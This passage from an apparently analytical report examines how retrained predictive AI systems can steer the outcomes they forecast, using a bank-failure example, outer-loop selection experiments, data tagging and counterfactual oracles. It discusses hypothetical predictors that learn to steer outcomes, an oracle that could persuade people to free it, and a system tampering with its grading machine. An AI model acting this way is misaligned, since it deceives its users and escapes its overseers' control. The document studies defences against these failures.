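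This also affects the paper's main safety result, an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks with similar losses, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million for one run, and at most twenty in a million over twenty runs if the assumptions held each time.

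Under the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if deploying it raises the posterior probability of a harmful event by more than a set amount. If the posterior probability that the small lenders will fail is already close to 1 whatever anyone announces, then a Predictor that sets off another bank run barely raises it and doesn't count as dangerous. The probability of a "dangerous" Predictor could therefore stay tiny even if 90% of banks closed each year.

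Bengio and colleagues have a substantial reply to these worries. A later run treats the consequences of earlier answers like any other evidence and reweights theories by how well they explain it. A Predictor can't gain by manipulating future data, because its own run uses a fixed dataset and doesn't reward it for what later runs learn. The harms they have in mind, such as a system escaping human control, also need many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot guardrail that must misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgment independently had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, although the theorem itself doesn't assume independence. If the evidence shows that earlier answers caused the closures, an honest posterior will include that explanation in plain language for auditors to read, and the Guardrail's estimate of harm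 will rise.

This argument is a good answer to the fear that retraining could gradually produce a hidden goal, but a weaker answer to drift. The theorem limits coordinated departures from the posterior, whereas in the bank and counter examples the Predictor matches the posterior exactly and the posterior itself has moved. We can hope that an honest posterior will favor the right explanation only if the records vary enough to reveal it.

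The paper partly acknowledges this. Its guarantees are relative to the posterior, not the truth, and it treats whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards as a separate question. It also requires the prior and the data collection to be neutral, meaning that nobody should design them to bring about a particular effect. The paper considers such an effect hard to produce on purpose and very unlikely to arise by accident, and it leaves deliberate attacks out of scope. Closures caused by an earlier forecast are neither deliberate nor purely accidental, because nobody chose them for their effect on the next Predictor, but the system still helped to produce them. The guarantee also covers only a single Predictor, and the paper leaves the interaction of several to future work, although successive versions do interact through the dataset.

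### Selecting among models in an outer loop

Experiments can partly answer whether selection for influence happens in practice. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this question in tiny test environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They distinguish an incentive that exists from one that a learning algorithm can detect. For instance, a system might do better by changing its users, but an algorithm that gets no feedback on how its outputs affect later users will not learn to change them. The incentive is then hidden, and changing the algorithm can reveal it.

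In one test, the system predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the system predicts above 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying at the next step and is easy to predict. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step. If the other number has a variance of 1, this reduces the expected squared error at the next step by 1. Over time, the system therefore has a lower total error if it predicts just above 0.5, even though zero is its best estimate of the number.

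Krueger and colleagues trained a simple learner by gradient descent, which adjusts it a little at each step to reduce the current error. The learner passed the test because its training didn't take the later saving into account. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the algorithm replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% at regular intervals. Although the measure of performance had not changed, many learners now failed the test by giving the distorted prediction, especially when the population was large and the intervals between replacements were short.

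A second test, in which an agent played a game against its own previous move, gave similar results. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its score on the current step, so it should never cooperate. With the outer loop and a large population, agents often cooperated anyway.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, learned to cooperate without the outer loop in 10 of 30 experiments, although only from a specially chosen starting point. An agent that usually repeats its last move is usually cooperating when it receives the reward for having cooperated earlier, so it credits the reward to its current move instead of the earlier one. Similarly, a new version of a predictor that resembles the old one could be credited with good results that the old one's answers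 helped produce.

Their third experiment was a toy news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Seeing an article raised a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With the outer loop selecting for accuracy, recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and by more. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Below 60% accuracy, users changed less with the outer loop than with ordinary training, so only fairly strong recommenders seem to have exploited the incentive.

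All three environments are deliberately crude, and the researchers built into each one a chance to influence the data. The experiments show that choosing among models can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides, but not how strong the effect would be for a large network released to the public.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so when one learner improves its copy, the next learner gets the benefit. In the first two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news recommender, it had no clear effect on how much the users changed. The researchers had expected this, because the copies diverge and a recommender suited to one audience no longer suits another.

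Context swapping would be even less useful for the banks. It prevents a learner from benefiting later from a change it caused, because another learner has taken over that environment by then. But a bank forecast changes the same outcome used to score it, so the version that made the forecast benefits immediately.

### Choosing versions by their track record

A company that runs several versions of a predictor and keeps the one with the best record has built its own outer loop. Suppose it releases two versions in two similar countries, and banks in both follow the curve with a calm failure rate of 25%. One version forecasts 25% and the other 90%. Both are right on average, but the second has about half the squared error for each bank, so the company would adopt it everywhere.

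A result by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, makes the pressure explicit. They consider the expected score of a forecast on an outcome that the forecast influences, and show that the slope of this score splits into two terms. For squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, the slope at a forecast of q is

2(f(q) − q) + f′(q)(2q − 1),

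where f′(q) is the slope of the response curve. The first term pulls the forecast toward the real frequency. The second rewards moving the outcome away from 50%, where it is hardest to predict. Ordinary retraining responds only to the first term because it treats past outcomes as fixed, whereas selection on measured accuracy responds to both.

In the original bank example, the first term at a forecast of 55% is 0.1 and the second is 0.2, so two thirds of the pressure on the forecast comes from its influence on the outcome. For the biased coin, the only accurate forecast is 75%. The first term is zero there, but the second is still 0.1. The two terms cancel at about 83%, the exaggerated forecast with the lowest error.

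A developer who makes only small adjustments won't always find these gains. At a forecast of 25% on the modified bank curve, the curve is flat and both terms are zero, so a developer who tried 24% and 26% would see no reason to change the forecast. Only a comparison with a very different version would show that 90% scores better. A developer that releases one or two versions a year makes few such comparisons, and chance would probably decide many of them. The pressure to steer outcomes would be stronger for a developer that tests hundreds of variants on live users.

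The ban on consequence-dependent signals seems to rule this out, but its scope is a little unclear. The formal requirement covers the rules used by one training process, but Bengio and colleagues go further in their introduction, saying that deployment outcomes should not shape the selection of future Predictors. On that wording, a developer could not use a version's record in the world to decide which version to keep. That rule would be hard to follow, since users care about that record. Customers could also create the same selection pressure without the developer's help, by leaving a supplier whose forecasts missed for one whose forecasts came true.

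Whether retraining rewards steering depends partly on how the developer compares candidate versions. If the developer scores them all on the same records, such as last year's closures, no candidate gains from its own influence, because none of them was in use when the closures happened. This test favours candidates that agree with the effects of the old version, so it can prolong drift, but it doesn't reward a new kind of steering. Retraining creates pressure to steer when the developer scores each version on outcomes that its own answers helped to produce.

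### Would a pure predictor learn to steer anyway?

Members of an AI safety forum have debated whether a system could pick up such incentives from prediction alone, with no one choosing among versions. The debate began with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Abram Demski's story about an imagined prediction machine. John_Maxwell replied that a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. The machine's model of the world may include a device that makes predictions, but nothing in the model identifies that device as the machine itself. He gave the example of a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, realises that publishing this would lower the price, and looks for something to write that will still be true after people read it. He argued that this search is an extra step, which a system that simply fits data would not take unless somebody built it in.

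Evan Hubinger disagreed because training favours simple networks. If the data contain enough about the system being trained that the network has to model it, the network would store the same prediction process twice, once to make predictions and once to describe the system that makes them. He expected the two copies to merge, which would give the network something like a sense of which system it is. John_Maxwell answered that training data usually contain little about the model being trained. That would no longer be true once engineers retrained a Scientist AI on records of its own answers.

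Lukas Finnveden thought much of the disagreement came from the training method. He agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes would probably end up as John_Maxwell described. But if the system predicts the future and training then scores those predictions by what happens, he thought training would favour versions that find fixed points. He added that people might set this up believing it was ordinary prediction, when it was closer to reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* similarly treats a learner trained on settled data as having no incentive to consider the downstream effects of its processing.

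Repeated retraining falls between these two cases. In each run, the gradients reward a network for matching the closures and never for causing them, even though an earlier version may have caused them. Careful credit assignment, which means controlling which outcomes training may use to reward which predictions, can keep the gradients from rewarding influence. This works most cleanly when nobody has read a prediction before its outcome enters training, a condition that retraining on public forecasts doesn't meet.

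Even without a reward for influence, a network that learns about its own past can speed up the drift. Demski's example is a person who tends to do what the machine predicts. The predictions make the person's behavior more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and together they settle into an unintended fixed point. If the machine anticipates part of this process, he noted, it will "jump ahead" and reach the fixed point within its own calculation. In the bank example, a Predictor that had learned how depositors respond might go from 55% to 90% in one year instead of three.

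A commenter called Bunthut described a hypothetical network that has come to believe a certain prediction device always makes the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. The device is in fact the network. When asked about something that depends on the device's answer, the network works out which prophecy the device would make and gives that as its own answer. The answer comes true, so the belief looks correct. The network does not have the goal of making paperclips, and its records could not reveal any error.

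Retraining could produce a belief like that. After several years of panic, an accurate log would show that the system had forecast a high failure rate for small lenders every year and had been right. A later Predictor trained on this log might reasonably infer that the system's forecasts for small lenders are always high and always come true. If it were asked how many small lenders will fail next year, it would expect a high forecast to be published and would therefore answer 90%.

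## Logging answers, tagging affected data and leaving data out

The log in that example was accurate, and leaving it out of the dataset would not have helped, because a Predictor trained on the closures alone would also answer 90%. Engineers need a log mainly so that they can label the data that past answers may have influenced, or drop that data before the next training run.

### What a log needs to contain

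A useful log has an entry for every question the system receives, including those it declines to answer. The table shows an invented entry about Castle, a small lender.

| Detail | Entry for Castle | What analysts can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and context | Will Castle close within a year, given its latest accounts? | Compare the answers that similar banks received |
| Version of the Predictor | Fourth training run, data up to December 2030 | Separate changes in the system from changes in the banks |
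| Raw output | 0.87 | Find similar banks that rounding placed on either side of a cut-off |
| Released answer, or a note that the Scaffold withheld it | 0.9 | Know what depositors could have read |
| Time of release | 3 March 2031, 09:00 | Check that the forecast came before the closure |
| Recipients | The banking regulator, which published it | Work out who could have reacted |
| Probability of releasing that answer | 0.95 | Correct for the system answering about some banks more often than others |

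The design by Bengio and colleagues already covers much of this. It records the source, venue and time of each communication act, identifies each released answer by the question and the dataset behind it, and marks withheld answers with a special value. Engineers would have to add the recipients and the release probability.

The release probability is the detail engineers are most likely to leave out. Suppose there are 100 fragile lenders and 100 sound ones. Without a forecast, 30% of the fragile lenders and 10% of the sound ones would fail, or 20% overall. Each fragile lender has a 90% chance of receiving a forecast, and each sound lender has a 10% chance. On average, 10 fragile lenders and 90 sound ones would receive no forecast, and 3 of the fragile lenders and 9 of the sound ones would fail. Their failure rate is 12%, well below the 20% expected if no lender received a forecast.

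An analyst with the log can count each failure as 1 divided by the probability that the bank received no forecast. This gives 3/0.1 + 9/0.9 = 40 failures among 200 lenders, or 20% again. The same method corrected the patrol records in the policing example. An analyst who could see which lenders were fragile could also compare lenders within each group, but using the release probability works even if the dataset doesn't include the system's reasons for answering.

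This correction works only if every lender has some chance of not receiving a forecast. A Guardrail with a fixed threshold always withholds an answer in some cases and never in others, so the release probability is always 0 or 1 and the correction fails.

A complete log would also be sensitive, since a list of people who asked which banks might fail could start a run. The developer might have to record groups of recipients instead of individual names, which would make it harder to trace an answer's effects.

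### An answer recorded beside its outcome

In the next dataset, Castle's forecast and its closure could become two records:

> Communication act: on 3 March 2031 at 09:00, version 4 of the system gave the banking regulator a probability of 0.9 that Castle would close within a year.
>
> Factual observation: Castle closed on 12 March 2031.

From the closure alone, a network can learn only that lenders like Castle sometimes close. With both records, it also has evidence that a forecast came first and reached someone who could act on it. In the earlier example, where 83% of small lenders failed overall, pairing these records across many banks would let the network learn that 90% failed after a forecast and 20% failed without one. It would still have to determine whether the forecast caused the difference.

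The log also helps with copied text. If five newspapers predict Castle's closure on 4 March, the network can link all five articles to the previous day's forecast instead of counting them as five independent warnings.

The exact times of forecasts and closures can reveal patterns that yearly totals hide. Suppose the system publishes its forecast in March one year, June the next and October the year after, and closures jump within two weeks each time. Weak lenders would have little reason to fail on that schedule, so the pattern suggests the forecast plays a part. The evidence would be much weaker if the regulator always published the banks' accounts on the same day as the forecast. The jumps would also overstate the forecast's effect on yearly closures, because some of these lenders, like Harbour, would have failed later in the year anyway.

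Bengio and colleagues allow the output of a computation that somebody ran to be entered as a factual observation, so the dataset can record as fact that the system returned 0.9. But if the contextualization software shortened this to "Castle's probability of closing is 0.9" and marked it as factual, the next Predictor would treat its predecessor's prediction as a measurement. The answer is strong evidence about what depositors read but almost no new evidence about Castle's finances, because the system based it on records that are still in the dataset.

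The wording of the claim matters too, because the network must also assign a probability to whatever a communication act asserts. "Castle's probability of closing was 0.9" could be true if someone published the forecast and false if nobody did. A careful entry would therefore state that the figure accounts for the forecast's publication.

To be sure of overlap, someone has to vary the answers deliberately, for example by withholding some at random, because a log only records variation that already exists. If the system gives every small lender the same forecast on the same date each year, the log adds only a column of identical entries. The evidence from timing came from differences in release dates, which the log only recorded.

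### Tagging records by their history

Engineers can use the log to tag each record as "unaffected" if the system's answers could not have influenced it, "affected" if people could have acted on an answer before the event, or "unknown" if the log doesn't show which. The network trains on the tagged records. To ask what would happen without the system, a user adds the "unaffected" tag to the question.

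*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a label changes what a network learns. A language model trained on a mixture of unlabeled Wikipedia and Reddit text has to infer the source from the words so far, and its prediction of the next word is an average over the possible sources. If the input includes a label for the source, the model no longer has to infer it. Similarly, tags would let a Predictor return 90% for "affected" small lenders and 20% for "unaffected" ones instead of the average.

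Distinguishing factual observations from communication acts doesn't show whether a forecast influenced an outcome. Castle's closure is a factual observation whether or not a forecast caused it, so the record needs a separate tag for the forecast's possible influence.

### Whether language models use tags

The available experiments tagged text by its reliability, tone or source. None tagged outcomes that a model's earlier answers had influenced, but the experiments can still show whether a network uses tags at all.

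Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model gives more weight to new text carrying a tag that was reliable in the past. They used Pythia, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a dataset of 4,000 famous people, each given a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training examples were definitions linking an alias to a name, and others were questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

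The researchers then trained the model further on definitions of new aliases, without any questions about them. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, but it later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, each with new tags and aliases. Because the tags were random strings, the model must have learned their meaning from the data. The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging for a system much larger than Pythia.

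Other results from the same experiments are less encouraging:

- The model ignored the tags when they were right only half the time.
- When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them more than on whether a particular definition agreed with its answers. A wrongly tagged record could therefore mislead a network because the tag is usually right.
- The model absorbed some of the unreliable definitions too, which slightly reduced its accuracy.
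- In one test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. A network may not be cautious about records with an unfamiliar tag, so the meaning of "unknown" would also have to come from training.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. The classifier failed for their standard format, which suggests that the tag influenced what the model learned but was not stored in a form the model could retrieve later. A Predictor might similarly learn less from affected records and yet be unable to report whether a belief came from them.

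In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned language models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. Some versions of the documents cited well-known institutions, some cited invented ones and some cited none, but the training instilled the false facts about equally well in every version. It worked better when the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly. The result probably differs from the Pythia experiment because the tags there predicted which definitions were right, while here nothing in training linked an institution's name to accuracy. A tag seems to help only if the training data contain cases that show what it means.

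A model trained on tagged data can also be asked questions under a chosen tag. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Automatic scoring programs rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers placed a "good" or "bad" marker before it. They later used the "good" marker when asking the model for text. In the experiment on offensive language, the model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

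The markers worked better the earlier training used them. In the experiment on personal information, such as addresses, the score for unwanted content was 0.0013 when training used markers throughout, 0.0018 when it used them only in the second half and 0.0023 when it used them only in the last tenth. Engineers who want a Scientist AI to use history tags should probably add them from the start. But the markers did not give full control. When another model searched for prompts that produced unwanted text, the scores kept rising over ten rounds.

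Later work applied similar labels to larger datasets. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed the web address of each document before its text, then removed the addresses near the end of training so that the model could also work without them. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33%, and supplying suitable addresses after training reduced harmful output. The researchers don't know how the addresses help. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scattered a warning token through unsafe passages but not safe ones. The finished model can then avoid continuations likely to contain the token.

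When a tag is part of a query's ordinary text, the rest of the text can counteract it. As Castillo and colleagues put it, the model's belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context". For example, a user might ask for the "unaffected" failure rate but begin with "Now that depositors are withdrawing their money". Castillo and colleagues built a model that predicts text using labels from a separate input channel, which the text cannot change. Their 3-billion-parameter version followed its labels more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts, and it held up better against prompts designed to override the labels. Its labels describe the text's content, such as its topic, so the experiment supports supplying labels this way but is not evidence for labelling histories.

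### Asking a network to assume something

When given the "unaffected" tag, the network has to answer as if something usually false were true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to teach a model to do this for any statement. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on synthetic documents that each assumed a false fact, stated in a tagged field before the document. They then put new false facts in the field and checked whether the model treated them as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the share of answers in which it did rose from 0.09 before this training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

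When a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model abandoned the fact more often than a model trained specifically on that fact. The model also did worse on events after its knowledge cut-off, because it had no earlier knowledge of them and attributed the fact to the prompt. This is a concern for retraining, which is meant to teach the network about recent events. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the test easier.

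Sutradhar and Roger included some training documents with true facts in the field, since otherwise the model could have learned that the field signals a falsehood. If engineers marked bank records as "affected" only in years of panic, the network could likewise learn that the tag means panic. They would need to tag calm years too, including years when a forecast of 10% kept depositors calm.

A model can follow an assumption and still give a wrong answer. For example, it could fully assume that nobody published a forecast but have no good evidence about how many lenders would fail.

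### Where tags fail

Tags are reliable only if the information used to assign them is accurate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a document's metadata, such as its web address, is an observation that someone could fake or mislabel. By the same reasoning, a network asked for the "unaffected" rate predicts the rate among records with that tag, which may differ from the rate that would occur without the system.

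The most obvious problem is that answers spread outside the log. If a regulator mentions a forecast at dinner, or another company's chatbot repeats the figure from a newspaper article, the log still shows only one recipient. Suppose 100 small lenders are tagged "unaffected" because the log contains no forecast about them. Depositors at 20 of them heard a gloomy forecast anyway, and 18 of those lenders fail. Of the other 80, 16 fail, the usual 20%. The network then learns a failure rate of 34% for unaffected lenders, which is 14 points too high.

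Engineers could avoid this error by marking more records "unknown", but if the forecasts are public, nearly every recent record might then be unknown. This could include records on other topics, since a bank forecast that leads to job losses in a town also affects its unemployment figures, its house prices and perhaps its next election.

Missing tags may matter less if they are missing at random. Korbak and colleagues mention later work that reduced toxicity by marking only a fraction of the training data. But the gaps in a log are unlikely to be random, because an employee who pastes an answer into a private email leaves no further trace, while a formal request to the system creates a complete entry. A network could therefore learn the effect of official announcements and wrongly apply it to rumours.

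A tag that never varies among similar cases adds almost no information. If the system publishes a forecast for every small lender from 2031 onward, all records of small lenders from then on are tagged "affected" and all earlier ones "unaffected". The tag then adds nothing to the date, and it can't help the network answer a question about an unaffected small lender in 2040, because there are no records of one.

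Tags can also mislead when they vary. In the example of fragile and sound lenders, 12% of the lenders without a forecast failed, because most of them were sound. A network could learn the "unaffected" tag perfectly and return 12%, although 20% of all the lenders would fail without a forecast. To estimate the 20% rate correctly, the network also needs each lender's condition or the release probabilities in the log.

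Storing detailed logs is therefore safer than storing only the three tags. Castillo and colleagues warn that developers who choose a small set of labels and later need others have to restart the whole training process. A Scientist AI is retrained anyway, so if the log has enough detail, engineers can recalculate the tags for each run, for example when they learn that a chatbot had been repeating forecasts.

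### Recognising text that came from a model

When the log doesn't show where a piece of text came from, engineers can try to tell from the text itself, for example by training a classifier to recognise the style of language models. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 newly collected articles came from a model, and that the classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the articles that people wrote. It would flag 125 articles, 45 of them written by people, and miss 20 that came from a model. When most text comes from people, even a small error rate on their articles produces many false alarms. Detection also gets harder as models improve, because their training teaches them to predict human writing.

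Developers can make a model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark as the model writes it. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. In ordinary text, about half the words are favoured ones. If the watermark raises this to 70%, a 200-word passage has about 140 favoured words instead of 100, which would happen by chance far less than once in a million passages. A 20-word sentence has about 14 instead of 10, but about 6% of ordinary sentences would have at least that many by chance.

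Watermarks therefore work best on long passages that nobody has edited. A journalist who rewrites a passage replaces most of the favoured words. Detection also requires the key, so a company can recognise its own system's text but not a competitor's unless the competitor cooperates. People who run an openly available model on their own computers can turn the watermark off.

Watermarking a Scientist AI's answers is difficult for a more basic reason, which is that each released answer is a probability. Google's translation service could watermark its output because it produced whole sentences. An answer like "0.9" is too short to carry a watermark, and a person who reports it writes the surrounding sentence.

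A provenance record is a signed statement attached to a file that identifies who made the file and with what software. It doesn't depend on word choice, so it works for short answers as well as long ones. But copying the text into a new document usually loses the record, and as long as most documents have no record, a missing one is little evidence of where the text came from. A signature can also show which organisation published an article without showing where its author got the forecast.

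Even a perfect detector of model-written text would only partly solve the problem, because it couldn't identify events that a model influenced. It would flag a language model's summary of a football match, which has nothing to do with bank forecasts, but miss the supervisor's record of Castle's closure, even though the forecast may have caused that closure. Detection can still help to remove copies and to trace the spread of an answer.

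### Leaving records out

Engineers could avoid tagging by leaving affected data out of training. The strictest version is to train only on data from before the system's first release. Later Predictors could use better networks and more computing power, but their dataset would never contain effects of the system's answers, so the loop could not start through training.

The drawback is that the system's knowledge goes out of date. A Predictor whose training data ends in December 2030 has no information about a banking law passed in 2033. Hubinger and colleagues add that a language model has to infer when a text was written, and that it's unclear whether a model trained only on past data can predict later periods well. Users could supply recent facts in their questions, but the system would have influenced some of those facts. If a user writes that ninety of a hundred small lenders closed last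 year, the Predictor might reasonably forecast another bad year, and the feedback loop would return without any retraining.

A cut-off date also may not exclude all affected data. Documents can be written long after the events they describe, so a history of the 2020s published in 2035 could reflect what the system made people think was important. An old web page may contain new edits. Data from before the cut-off can still be affected by earlier forecasts from other AI systems, credit-rating agencies or governments.

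A less strict version keeps recent data but drops the records tagged "affected". This causes selection bias, because the cases the system answers questions about are not a random sample. In the example of fragile and sound lenders, dropping every bank with a forecast leaves mostly sound ones, so the next Predictor learns a 12% failure rate instead of 20%. In the hospital simulation by Vaid and colleagues, dropping the patients whose care the model had changed did not fully restore the later models' performance.

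Dropping only the outcomes that the forecast seems to have caused would be worse. Suppose the system announces a 90% chance of failure and ninety of a hundred lenders close, twenty of which would have closed anyway. If engineers correctly identify the seventy extra closures and delete them, twenty closures and ten survivors remain. The next Predictor then learns a failure rate of 67%, more than three times the true rate without a forecast. The seventy lenders would have survived without the forecast, so deleting them removes most of the lenders that should count as survivors.

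Korbak and colleagues made the only direct comparison between tagging and exclusion, by also training models on data from which they had removed low-scoring documents. Exclusion was among the most effective ways to reduce unwanted text, but in two of their three experiments it reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how far the model's predictions moved from those of a much stronger model. Tagging usually gave a better balance between reducing unwanted text and keeping general ability, although exclusion did as well or better on a test of programming ability. Korbak and colleagues conclude that undesirable text should stay in the training data with a label. This supports tagging where the alternative is to discard useful information. However, nobody can tell from a bank's closure record whether a forecast caused the closure, whereas a reader can judge whether a sentence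 is offensive by reading it.

Engineers could also leave data out as a check, training one Predictor on the full dataset and another only on data from before the first release. If the two give similar answers about small lenders, the loop has probably had little effect on that question. If the Predictor trained on the full dataset answers 90% and the other answers 20%, either the lenders have become weaker since the cut-off or the forecasts are causing them to close. Engineers can't tell which from these two Predictors, because neither dataset shows what happens today to lenders that receive no forecast.

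## Withholding some answers to obtain unaffected outcomes

The Scaffold can withhold forecasts for randomly chosen lenders to find out what happens to them when no forecast is released. Suppose a country has 1,000 small lenders and the Predictor gives each a 90% chance of failing within the year. The Scaffold picks 100 at random and releases nothing about them, but releases the 90% figure for the other 900. By the end of the year, 20 of the 100 lenders with no released forecast have failed, compared with 810 of the other 900.

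Of the 1,000 lenders, 830 failed, so a Predictor trained on the pooled closures would return 83%. In the holdout, 20% failed. Because the holdout was drawn at random, the two groups should be alike in everything except the forecast, including things nobody recorded. The 70-point gap between the groups is therefore a fair estimate of the forecast's effect, as long as the forecasts for the 900 did not also affect the 100.

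With only 100 lenders in the holdout, chance still matters. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 points, so the true rate without a forecast probably lies between 12% and 28%. Halving the error would take 400 withheld lenders. Merely detecting the forecast's effect takes far fewer. If 90% of these lenders were going to fail anyway, the chance that two or fewer of ten withheld lenders would fail is below one in two million. (Both calculations again treat the failures as independent.)

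The lottery has to be separate from the Guardrail, because the lenders whose answers the Guardrail withholds tend to be fragile.

### Weighting by the chance of being withheld

Inverse-propensity weighting is the usual name for the correction that earlier recovered the 20% rate from the log of fragile and sound lenders. For a holdout, the formula is:

rate without a forecast = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the withheld lenders.

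N is the number of lenders, yᵢ is 1 if lender i failed and 0 if it survived, and pᵢ is the probability that lender i was withheld. In the example, every pᵢ is 0.1, so the 20 failures among withheld lenders become 20 / 0.1 = 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Each lender's probability of being announced is 0.9, so the 810 failures among announced lenders become 810 / 0.9 = 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. These are the same two rates we already had, because every lender had the same probability of being withheld.

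Weighting becomes useful when the designers want to withhold some answers less often than others. Suppose 500 of the lenders are fragile and 500 are sound, and that, as before, 30% of the fragile ones and 10% of the sound ones fail without a forecast. The regulator is more reluctant to withhold warnings about fragile lenders, so the Scaffold withholds forecasts for 20 fragile lenders and 80 sound ones. Six fragile and eight sound lenders fail, which is 14% of the holdout, and weighting brings the estimate back to 20%. The estimate is less precise, however, because each fragile failure now counts 25 times. One more would move the estimate by 2.5 points, and the standard error rises from about 4 points to 5.4.

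### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes training an oracle only on the answers that are withheld. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle maximises its reward, is arbitrarily intelligent, and could give at least one answer that would persuade people to set it free. The aim is to reward such a system for accuracy without rewarding it for influence.

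Someone asks the oracle for the value of F, which can be anything measurable, such as a share price in three months. The oracle produces an answer o. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs, and then no person ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the real value of F, and rewards the oracle for how close it came. If no erasure occurs, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The rule is

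R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 if it was not. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one with the highest expected value when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)².

If an answer is erased with probability ε, the oracle's expected reward is ε times its expected score given erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so the outcome F cannot depend on it, and the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F in a world where its answer stays hidden. The oracle gains no reward by manipulating people into freeing it, because the episode has already ended with a reward of zero whenever people can read the answer.

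In the bank example, let F be 1 if a lender fails and 0 if it survives, and let ε = 0.1. An oracle that answers 20% has an expected reward of −0.1 × 0.16 = −0.016, and one that answers 90% has an expected reward of −0.1 × 0.65 = −0.065. If training had scored released answers instead, an answer of 90% would have had an average squared error of 0.09. An answer of 20% would have had 0.10, because only 10% of the lenders fail after it. The same scoring rule therefore gives the ruinous 90% forecast a better score when applied to released answers, and the harmless 20% forecast a better score when applied to hidden answers.

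Withholding answers also helps a developer choose between two versions of a Predictor by their track records. In the earlier example with a calm failure rate of 25%, a version that forecast 90% scored better than one that forecast 25%, because its own forecast had made the outcomes predictable. Among withheld lenders, 20% fail whichever version is in use, so the squared errors are about 0.16 for the 25% forecast and 0.65 for the 90% forecast, and the developer would correctly keep the version that forecast 25%.

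The scheme works only if the system cannot influence the lottery or the grading. Someone must also be able to check the answer after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which the oracle can learn from only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Nobody may then put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would be predicting outcomes influenced by the second one's answer.

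### Random selection of training cases

The argument so far is about a reward-maximising agent, which a Scientist AI is supposed not to be. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) restates the scheme in ordinary machine-learning terms, which apply more easily to a Scientist AI. The system learns by supervised training, which compares its answers with labels, and its answers must not influence how anyone produces those labels. It keeps learning so that it can adjust as the world changes. A random draw decides which cases are used for training, and in these terms "erasure" just means that the draw has picked a case.

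Dai took the random draw from Paul Christiano's post *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The draw comes after the system has answered, so the system cannot treat the cases that will train it differently from the cases that people will use. Good behaviour on the training cases should therefore carry over to the cases people use, which is not true of good behaviour on a dataset collected years before release.

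A Scientist AI would learn in separate training runs, not continuously, so the rule would apply to each new dataset. A new outcome that the system's answer could have affected would be included only if the draw withheld that answer. In the bank example, each retraining would then start from a failure rate of about 20%, whatever the previous version had told everyone else, so the climb from 55% to 90% could not happen.

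Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke had oversold their designs by calling them both safe and useful. Training might produce a network that pursues something other than accuracy on the current case. A capable network might also predict that a hostile group will control the records that grade it, and shape its answers to suit that group. A commenter on Dai's post objected that the grading happens on a physical machine, which a sufficiently capable system could try to tamper with. These are worries about agents, and Bengio and colleagues have separate arguments against them. The random draw largely addresses the drift described in this report, but it creates another problem.

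### An estimate that release makes wrong

Suppose engineers train the next Predictor on the holdout, and the Scaffold releases its answer of 20% for the 900 lenders outside the next holdout. Depositors who see that answer stay calm, and only 10% of those lenders fail, as the response curve implies. The failure rate in the next holdout is 20% again, so the 10-point error repeats every year however much holdout data the engineers collect.

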